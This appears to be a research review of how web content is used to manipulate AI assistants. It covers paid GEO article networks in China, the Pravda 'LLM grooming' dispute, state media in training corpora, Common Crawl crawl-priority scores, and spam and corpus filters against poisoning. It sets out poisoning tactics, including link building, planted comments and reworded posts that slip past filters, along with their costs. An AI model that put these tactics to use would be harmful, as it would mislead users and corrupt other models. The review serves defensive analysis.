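| Google AI Mode | 0% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Nobody measured how often assistants named these clients before they started paying, so the paid articles may not explain the 52% rate, even if it seems high for a minor brand. Some clients were also getting genuine coverage. The researchers selected clients that had kept buying articles, which may have excluded those that saw no benefit and stopped. With only 14 questions, even the gap between clients and leaders could be due to chance.

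The comparison between assistants is also inconclusive. On the questions used to trace citations, Wenxin cited the network most and named the network's clients most often, in 74% of answers. On the questions about the other 14 clients, it ranked fifth of the eight assistants for how often it named them.

Where an article appeared seems to have strongly affected whether assistants cited it. Among the accounts that had published for the clients in the citation test, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a platform run by its owner, Baidu. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found a similar concentration in Baidu's AI search overviews. A single Baidu site accounted for 27% of source appearances, while the top site in Google's Chinese-language overviews accounted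 for about 7%.

Among the 14 clients, Tang and colleagues found no link between the number of articles placed and how often answers named the client. The sample was small and all of these clients had published heavily, but a separate test of 40 clients with a wider range of volumes found no link either.

Once one or two of a client's articles are among the few pages an assistant reads, another hundred elsewhere on the web will add little. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* that only 8.3% of the brands in cited pages appeared in the answer, and that the best predictor of whether a brand appeared was how many of the cited sources mentioned it. Several of these researchers work for a firm whose tool monitors AI search for brands, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

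Page design may not explain much of the rest. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of two markets over 90 days, attributes most of the variation in citations to repeatable differences that page properties don't explain. This weakens the case for the FAQ boxes and summary panels that consultants sell as a way to get cited.

GEO vendors also advertise themselves through the network. When Tang and colleagues asked which vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes. However, paid articles didn't keep bad news out of most answers about whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, as 19 of 25 mentioned that a regulator had penalized it.

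### The March 2026 broadcast

On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster used its annual consumer-rights programme to show how GEO could promote a product that didn't exist. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, and gave it impossible features. As Wilkowski recounts, the insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold on a Chinese shopping site. According to Caixin Global (2026), the program wrote more than ten fake articles, and two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that the operator behind the program said on hidden camera that people in the industry were "basically poisoning" AI.

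The articles could not have entered a training corpus and then a released model within a few days, so the wristband must have reached the answers through retrieval. Chinese officials nevertheless use "data poisoning" for both routes. An official April notice, which GMT8 Press published in English, lists both malicious GEO marketing and tampering with training data as forms of AI data poisoning.

The notice launched a national campaign against misuse of AI. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that authorities removed or penalized more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals also cover impersonation, violent material and content that endangers children, so they don't measure how much GEO the campaign stopped. The China Advertising Association and the social platform Xiaohongshu were among those in the industry that also began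 work on standards and enforcement, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026).

In the network that Tang and colleagues were watching, the number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the articles changed. The programme had used ranked lists as its example, and titles presenting a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Part of the decline may have come before the broadcast, since the December figure is from three months earlier.

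The bicycle maker's campaign kept using rankings until the end of August, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the client's "real" standing. The regulator published a bulletin on September 2 that named malicious GEO marketing. The timing suggests that the vendor was reacting to it, but the client may have asked for something new.

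### Whether paid articles also reach training data

Nobody appears to have searched a training corpus for this network's articles, and the answers give only weak clues about whether models were trained on them. Answers named the client 15% of the time even when none of the pages they cited did. Zhen and colleagues similarly found that about 13% of brand mentions matched no page cited at the time. A model may have learned these names in training, but it may also have read pages that it didn't cite. Even a name learned in training could have come from genuine coverage.

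In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the 14 clients using a version of the model from July 2024, which named the clients in 43% of its answers. That version can't have been trained on articles from 2025 or 2026, so any effect those articles had must have come through retrieval. Asking newer models the same questions with web search switched off would be a better test of the effect of training.

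Some of the articles are likely to get into a corpus. Each placement is a whole page, so an extraction program is less likely to discard it as clutter than it is to discard a comment. Portals and other sites also republish the articles, which gives crawlers more chances to find them. Baidu owns both Baijiahao and Wenxin, so it could train on the articles without crawling, and then robots.txt would make no difference. But vendors write from templates, and 14% of the placements whose titles the researchers compared had a near-identical title on another account. Deduplication could remove many of these if their text is equally similar.

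### Links that may bring a crawler back

Some search-optimization specialists are already looking at training data. They are interested in harmonic centrality, a score that Common Crawl publishes for web domains and uses to decide where to crawl. The score of a domain x is the sum, over every other domain y, of

1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, one that is two links away adds 1/2, and one with no path to x adds nothing.

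Suppose no site links to the pharmacy until a popular site, which a million domains can reach in two links, adds a link to it. Those domains are now three links away from the pharmacy, so each adds 1/3 to its score, or about 333,000 in total. Links from 36 abandoned sites that no other site links to would add 36. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't split a site's influence among its outgoing links, so a link from a site with ten thousand outgoing links adds as much to the score as one from an equally well-connected site with ten.

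Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, explains why this might matter for training. Common Crawl visits high-scoring sites more often, so they appear in more of its monthly archives, which gives them more weight in training data. Burns works for Common Crawl and does search optimization and GEO at the software company Intuit. Burns describes a high-scoring domain as one that can easily reach others, but in the standard definition the links run towards the domain, so a site scores higher when others link to it.

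If Burns is right, link building could increase a site's share of a corpus. A consultant, Metehan Yesilyurt, has built a free tool for looking up the scores of about 18 million domains. Burns suggests that one link from a site at the core of the web could count for more than dozens from isolated sites. People who sell links on private blog networks or hacked sites could market them for this purpose too. Burns doesn't mention whether links marked nofollow count towards the score. If they do, a comment link on a popular blog could help spammers get into a corpus, though such links stopped helping them in Google's rankings in 2005.

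So far, this is mainly a theory among practitioners. Some evidence suggests that repeated visits lead to repeated text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual version. Removing duplicates across all the crawls would have left 58 million, so the average article appeared about twice. Deduplication across crawls, as in Olmo 3, would remove most of the advantage gained from repeated visits.

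Burns's evidence about AI answers bears more on retrieval than on training. In one consultant's preliminary analysis, AI systems cited the top Google result 46% to 48% of the time and the tenth result about 20% of the time. Burns notes that the highest-scoring domains, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that language models cite most, but leaves open how much this is due to training. No one appears to have published a test of whether raising a site's score leads Common Crawl to save more of its pages. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since the scores and the index of saved pages are both public, but finding out whether the extra pages changed a model would be much harder.

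### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard that Meduza (2025) summarizes. The Decoder notes that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI systems more than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming".

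A lack of readers may suggest that content is aimed at AI, as it did for the accounts on Bilibili, but there is another possible explanation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) points out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An organization that has to impress a sponsor may publish millions of articles whether or not any person or machine reads them.

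In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure the following month. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the citation to support the false claim.

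All 34 came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones that closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and none came from the three questions about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

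The criticism of NewsGuard is fair, and 33% is probably a poor guide to what ordinary users see. But the new study is also small, since it repeated the same 13 questions many times. Its conclusion treats data voids and deliberate manipulation as rival explanations, when both could be true. A data void explains why a chatbot used a Pravda page but not why somebody wrote the page. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would do well to choose subjects that nobody else covers. Riddle, a publication about Russia, also finds the two sets of results compatible. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) created 56 data voids and filled them with its own pages to study how an attacker could exploit such gaps.

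Neither side's test shows much about training. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network in Common Crawl, and its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held only 37 pages from the main English-language site in November 2024. Very little of that site's text could therefore have reached the chatbots through Common Crawl before the tests of March and April 2025. Any Pravda claims in their answers far more likely came from retrieval.

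A year later, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab attributes this partly to the site's robots.txt and its sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find them. Obeying publisher signals would not have kept these pages out, because the publisher wanted them crawled. The network has also gained links from Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 of them across 44 languages. These links are marked nofollow, so Common Crawl's crawler shouldn't follow them, but it could follow copies on other sites that lack the mark.

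DFRLab expects the archived pages to "almost certainly skew" future models. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since 40,000 pages is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion in each monthly crawl, and many may not pass a model builder's filters. DFRLab also couldn't test for an effect, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

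It did test the model on older propaganda. Given the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. This doesn't prove the site had no influence, because models can learn from text without being able to reproduce it. Common Crawl saved only empty pages from some sites in a pro-China network because their articles loaded through JavaScript, which its crawler doesn't run.

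Higher counts of Pravda text may include many documents that aren't propaganda. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, found nearly 2 million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. But the search went back to 2013, and two thirds of the documents it found were in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which ordinary newspapers also use the name. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% as outright propaganda. Even so, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes excluding the network's domains from the training data of a European model.

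### State media in training corpora

The best evidence that political text changes models through training concerns official state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, closely matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

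They then gave an existing 13-billion-parameter model further training on such text. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The test involved no retrieval, so the change must have come from training. But the documents came after the model's main training, which probably gave each one more influence than it would have had among billions of others, and an outside poisoner can't choose when in training a model sees their documents.

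Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. This is consistent with an effect of training data, though developers' later tuning could also contribute. Governments ran state media long before chatbots existed, so its influence on models may be an incidental benefit rather than a goal.

Publishers' decisions to block crawlers appear to have changed which state media end up in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues divided the state media outlets in English FineWeb into those under government editorial control, such as RT, and independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 classifications to every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The sharpest change came after late 2024, when the number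 of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers infer from the page counts that these outlets had opted out of crawling.

State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of the corpus to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Controlled outlets therefore reached 93% of state media mainly because most of the independent ones left the corpus, and a government didn't need to publish much more to increase its share. State media is more common in some smaller languages. It makes up 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual corpus and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and in both languages more than half of it comes from controlled outlets.

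## Tests of defences, from web-spam filters to corpus filters

Researchers built and tested several automatic filters for web spam between 2003 and 2011. The better ones caught more than four fifths of the spam in their tests, and a corpus builder could adapt some of them. But if a filter lets through a tenth of planted text, a poisoner only has to post ten times as much, which may still be easy. Some newer proposals would change how a builder treats comments or groups of related pages, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

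### Trust that spreads from hand-checked sites

Good pages rarely link to spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used this observation to make a little human checking go a long way. A person picks some reputable sites, called seeds, and their trust then spreads through links much as PageRank does:

trust(A) = 0.15 × s(A) + 0.85 × ( trust(T1)/C(T1) + … + trust(Tn)/C(Tn) )

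The terms are the same as in the PageRank formula, except for s(A), the page's share of the starting trust. PageRank gives every page the same starting score, whereas TrustRank gives a starting score only to the seeds.

The paper's example is a web of seven pages, with pages 2 and 4 as seeds. The two seeds each have an s of 1/2, and the other pages have 0.

| Page | Kind | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 0 |
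| 2 | Honest, seed | 0.18 |
| 3 | Honest | 0.12 |
| 4 | Honest, seed | 0.15 |
| 5 | Spam | 0.13 |
| 6 | Spam | 0.05 |
| 7 | Spam | 0.05 |

Page 1 is legitimate but gets no trust because no other page links to it. Page 5 is spam but scores higher than page 3, which is legitimate, because page 4 links to page 5 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.13. Some such links exist because spammers post them on unmoderated message boards. Nofollow was introduced the following year. If page 4 had been able to mark its link nofollow, and the search engine had ignored that link, all three spam pages would have scored zero.

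Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. One researcher examined 1,250 candidate seeds and accepted 178, all with content controlled by a clear authority such as a university or company. They then ranked the sites by trust, split them into 20 groups, and checked a sample of 748 by hand. The five most trusted groups contained almost no spam. When they ranked the sites by PageRank instead, nearly 20% of the sample in the second-highest group was spam.

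TrustRank worked less well further down its ranking. The ten most trusted groups held 55% of the honest sites in the sample. Of the sampled sites in those groups, 86% were honest, compared with 82% of the whole sample. These figures imply that a corpus builder who kept only those ten groups would remove about 59% of the spam sites and lose 45% of the honest ones. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no links from other sites and so received no trust. This does little harm in a search engine, which ranks such sites low anyway, but a corpus builder who filtered by trust would lose their text.

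TrustRank also does little against planted comments, because a reputable blog keeps its trust whatever strangers write under its posts. The researchers had a similar problem in their own sample, where they set aside 22 sites that hosted personal pages because each had too many contributors to count as either good or bad.

### The words on a page

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, looked for spam in the text itself. They took 17,168 English pages from a Microsoft search crawl, labelled each by hand and found that 13.8% were spam. They then measured features such as title length, average word length and how much each page could be compressed, since spammers often repeat keywords and repetitive text compresses well.

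The best single feature, compression, identified 27.9% of the spam. A set of decision trees that combined all the features identified 86.2%, but wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, or 1.3%.

These features describe a whole page, as do the length and repetition rules in modern training pipelines, so they can miss a short spam comment on a good blog. Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, for instance by adding common words to meaningless pages. A spammer today can have a language model write pages with ordinary statistics.

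### Whether a comment fits the post

A filter can avoid this weakness by judging each comment separately. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005), in *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, compared the words of a comment with those of the post above it. Their measure of the difference is a sum over words:

difference = sum of p(comment) × log( p(comment) / p(post) )

Here p(comment) is a word's share of all the words in the comment, and p(post) is its share of the words in the post. A word equally common in both adds nothing. If "casino" makes up 10% of a comment and 0.1% of the post, it adds 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46. Many words in a comment never occur in the post, which would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers mixed in each word's general frequency on the internet.

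The program sorts the comments on a page into two groups by their scores and treats the group further from the post as spam. It needs no examples of spam to learn from, and it works on pages a crawler has already saved.

Mishne and colleagues tested the method on 50 blog posts with 1,024 comments, of which 692 were spam. At its most accurate setting, it caught 605 of the spam comments (87%) but also flagged 87 of the 332 honest ones (26%). Many of the mistakes involved very short comments such as "That sounds cool". A corpus would lose little without those, but removing a quarter of the honest comments would still be a serious loss if the other flagged ones included useful answers.

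A spammer could get past this filter by copying phrases from each post. The researchers replied that a search engine would then find comments on many unrelated subjects all linking to one site. Someone who wants to influence a language model can leave out the link, so a corpus builder would have to look for a repeated brand name instead. The filter would also have trouble with a pharmacy recommendation on a health blog, because its words fit the subject.

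### Who added the link

West and colleagues relied more on behaviour, training a classifier on more than 40 features of links that people had added to Wikipedia. The edit summary was blank in about 88% of spam edits, compared with 17% of honest ones. In 40% of spam cases, one editor had added all the recent links to the site, compared with 15% of honest cases. The feature with the most weight was the number of links to the site from elsewhere on the web. The median was about 850 for honest links and 20 for spam.

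The classifier caught 64% of spam links while flagging 0.5% of honest ones, and 71% while flagging 1%. Using only data from Wikipedia itself, such as the edit summary and the history of each linked site, worked nearly as well as using all the features. The content of the linked page was the weakest evidence.

That is inconvenient for a corpus builder, who has a comment's text but usually can't see what else its author posted, or how quickly. Blogging platforms have much of that information. Graf and colleagues suggest that platforms and site owners require accounts, limit the rate of posting and flag repetitive comments. Requiring accounts would also lose some honest comments, because some readers won't register.

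The links in the test set were probably easier to classify than those on Wikipedia as a whole. The set contained 5,962 links with clear labels, only 2.5% of those collected, and the researchers acknowledged that many of the rest were ambiguous.

### What a filter costs the poisoner

If people added 100,000 links and 1% were spam, West's classifier at the stricter setting would flag 640 of the 1,000 spam links and 495 of the 99,000 legitimate ones. About 44% of the flagged links would be legitimate. On Wikipedia, somebody would have to check the flagged links or risk annoying contributors. A corpus builder could discard them all, since pipelines already throw away most of what they collect.

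Planted documents may be much rarer than 1%. If one in a million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents were planted, a filter with the same rates would remove about 6,200 of them, along with 48.5 million other documents. Those are only 0.5% of the documents that weren't planted, but removing them could matter if they came mainly from one kind of site, such as small blogs with few incoming links.

The second calculation is less encouraging. If the classifier caught planted documents at the same rate as spam links, 36% would get through, so a poisoner would need to plant about 2.8 times as many (1/0.36). Getting 250 comments into a corpus would then take about 530,000 pages, up from the 190,000 estimated earlier. At the illustrative price of $0.0001 per post, the cost would rise from $19 to $53.

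The table applies the same calculation to the other filters. Each faced different spam, so the figures don't show which is best.

| Filter | Spam caught | Honest material lost | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRank, keeping the ten most trusted groups | 59% | 45% of sites | 2.5 times |
| Page content | 86% | 1.3% of pages | 7.2 times |
| Comment compared with post | 87% | 26% of comments | 8.0 times |
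| Wikipedia links, stricter setting | 64% | 0.5% of links | 2.8 times |

Ntoulas and colleagues argued that "victory does not require perfection" as long as detection makes spam unprofitable. The amount of detection needed depends on the profit margin. A scheme that returns ten times its cost would still return 3.6 times its cost if 64% of posts failed and about 1.4 times if 86% failed, and would only break even at 90%. A filter therefore has to catch enough spam to eliminate the profit, whereas cutting off a spammer's income can end a scheme whatever its margin.

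Combining filters could help. If the page-content filter and the Wikipedia classifier made mistakes independently, only 5% of spam would pass both, and a poisoner would need 20 times as many posts. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a well-written comment is harder for any filter to catch. The calculations also ignore that filters tend to pass or reject identical copies together.

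Making each attempt more expensive may achieve more than catching a larger share of attempts. West and colleagues point out that spammers would have to register new domains to escape a bad reputation. A new domain costs a few dollars, which is tens of thousands of times the illustrative price of a comment.

### Filters tested on poisoned training data

More recent tests with language models suggest that filters easily remove crude poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025), for example, planted undisguised samples in pretraining data and reports that a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

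Filters did much worse when the poison looked normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which 100 planted examples were mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of mathematics exercises. The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions of these filters found none of the planted examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filters stopped standard poison but failed to stop one fine-tuning attack, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

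The last two tests used small collections for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Web pages differ from one another more than the examples in these collections do, which could make a planted page easier or harder to detect. But a plausible product recommendation resembles the examples that filters missed more than those they caught.

### Comments, open forms and repeated snapshots

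Graf and colleagues proposed three changes to how builders handle third-party content, but did not test them. The simplest is to recognize comments during text extraction and either drop them or filter them separately. A builder could then compare each comment with its post, as Mishne's filter does, before the extraction program merges the two into one document.

Extraction has to change for this to work, but making it more selective need not harm a model. *AICC* (2025) describes using a small language model to decide which parts of a page are real content. Models trained on the resulting text averaged 50.82% on 13 tests, about one point more than models trained on text from a different extractor. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of comments.

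Average scores can hide what a builder has lost, however. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that extractors with similar results on standard tests kept different parts of the web. Dropping every comment would affect only the 3.4% of crawled pages that have them, but some comments may contain corrections or advice that the post lacks. The loss would be far greater if the extractor treated forum threads as comments, because users write the whole page. But keeping forum threads would leave poisoners another place to post.

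Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. In the count by Graf and colleagues, these made up 23% of pages with comment systems, or about 0.8% of all crawled pages. Halving their weight would remove the equivalent of 0.4% of crawled pages, including the bloggers' own posts. It would also penalize bloggers who accept anonymous comments but check each one before it appears. Separating comments from posts would avoid most of this loss.

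The third idea is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. A builder could go further and keep only comments that appear in two snapshots taken several months apart. This would remove spam that a moderator had deleted between the snapshots, but it would also remove every recent honest comment and all comments on pages the crawler had visited only once.

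That rule would fail on neglected blogs, where nobody deletes the spam. A corpus builder might do better to look for comments that disappear between snapshots, since a moderator may have removed them. The builder could then drop copies of the same text collected from other sites where it is still online. Moderators also delete comments for being rude or off-topic, so it would be better to drop text only when several sites have removed it.

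### Counting coordinated pages once

Under all these measures, a poisoner can make up for losses by posting more. A builder could remove that advantage by treating coordinated pages as one source, so that a thousand articles for one client would carry the weight of one. To find such pages, the builder could look for signs like the shared titles and closely timed posts that helped Tang and colleagues trace the GEO network in China.

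The closest test used collections of captioned pictures. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for patterns shared by many items, on the reasoning that poisoned items have to push a model in the same direction. The filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some rival filters. But it also removed good items from unpoisoned collections, and the researchers caution that a shared pattern isn't always malicious.

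That caution applies to text too. News agencies, charities and companies publish the same material on many sites. Counting an agency report once would lose very little, because the other copies add no new information. The program would lose more if it merged independent reviews that happened to appear in the same week after a product launch.

A poisoner could respond by varying the wording and spreading the posts over time. A language model makes the rewording easy, but getting new accounts and keeping to a slow schedule are harder. Limiting each domain to a small share of the corpus would stop someone who fills one site with thousands of pages, but not someone who leaves a single comment on each of a thousand blogs.

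### Publisher signals as marks of distrust

A builder could also keep the nofollow and `ugc` marks that extraction now discards. A program could use them to decide which text to remove or give less weight, or they could stay beside the text as labels that the model is trained on. Labelling has the advantage of removing no legitimate text.

A label would give models information they currently lack. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which examines how well language models judge their sources, notes that models train on documents without details of their origin. Models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style, which a poisoner can imitate.

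Builders can add such details. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of its text. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters all learned more efficiently this way. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit came from showing the model which documents belonged together.

Training with metadata labels can make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied the method using artificial languages and found that a model that had relied on labels during training was less able to work out the nature of a text from a short passage.

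Labelling a claim as false may not make a model distrust it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on false documents that each began with an explicit warning that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. Training still increased the models' belief in the claims, though the warnings weakened the effect, mainly for the most outlandish claims. The models easily recognized the warnings when the researchers asked about them. Training did not implant the belief when the researchers instead told the model to pretend that the information was true.

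A `ugc` mark is far less explicit than that warning, so a model that only reads the mark will probably not learn to discount the comment. But the result comes from fine-tuning, and a model that saw the mark on billions of pages might learn more from it. For now, using the mark to remove or reduce text looks more reliable than leaving the model to interpret it.

Removal still discards honest text, though `ugc` identifies user-generated content more precisely than `nofollow` does. An extractor that recognizes comment sections could also label comments that contain no links, using the publisher's marks as extra evidence.

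### Obeying robots.txt as a defence

A crawler that obeys robots.txt avoids the false text that site owners put on forbidden pages as a trap, although it might find a copy elsewhere.

It also removes site owners' motive for setting traps, but only if most companies do it, because owners set traps in response to crawlers in general. Pharmacies, governments and opponents of AI would still have their own motives to poison data.

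Builders can also apply the rules to old data. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes filtering FineWeb and its multilingual version to remove text from websites that had since blocked popular AI crawlers. This removed more English text than text in other languages. To remove traps in the same way, a builder would have to check each page's path, because an owner may forbid only one folder.

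The loss in performance from excluding opted-out sites seems tolerable so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without data from these sites and concluded that developers could train capable models entirely on permitted data. However, the experiments used small models, and the performance gap may widen as more owners opt out.

Opting out of AI training is still rare on the ordinary web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites under five national domains and found that the share that opted out ranged from 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (the Czech Republic). The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, so they left out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, which included such sites, the rate was 4.30%.

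At these rates, obeying opt-outs would barely change the share of spam in a corpus. If spam made up 20% of pages and 4% of careful owners opted out while no spammers did, spam's share would rise to only 20.7%. The corpus would lose a much larger share of reputable news sites, most of which disallow at least one AI crawler.

An opt-out is weak evidence that a site deserves trust. Lawenda found that default settings chosen by web platforms and hosts produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Many opt-outs therefore indicate which company's software the owner uses, not how carefully the owner moderates comments.
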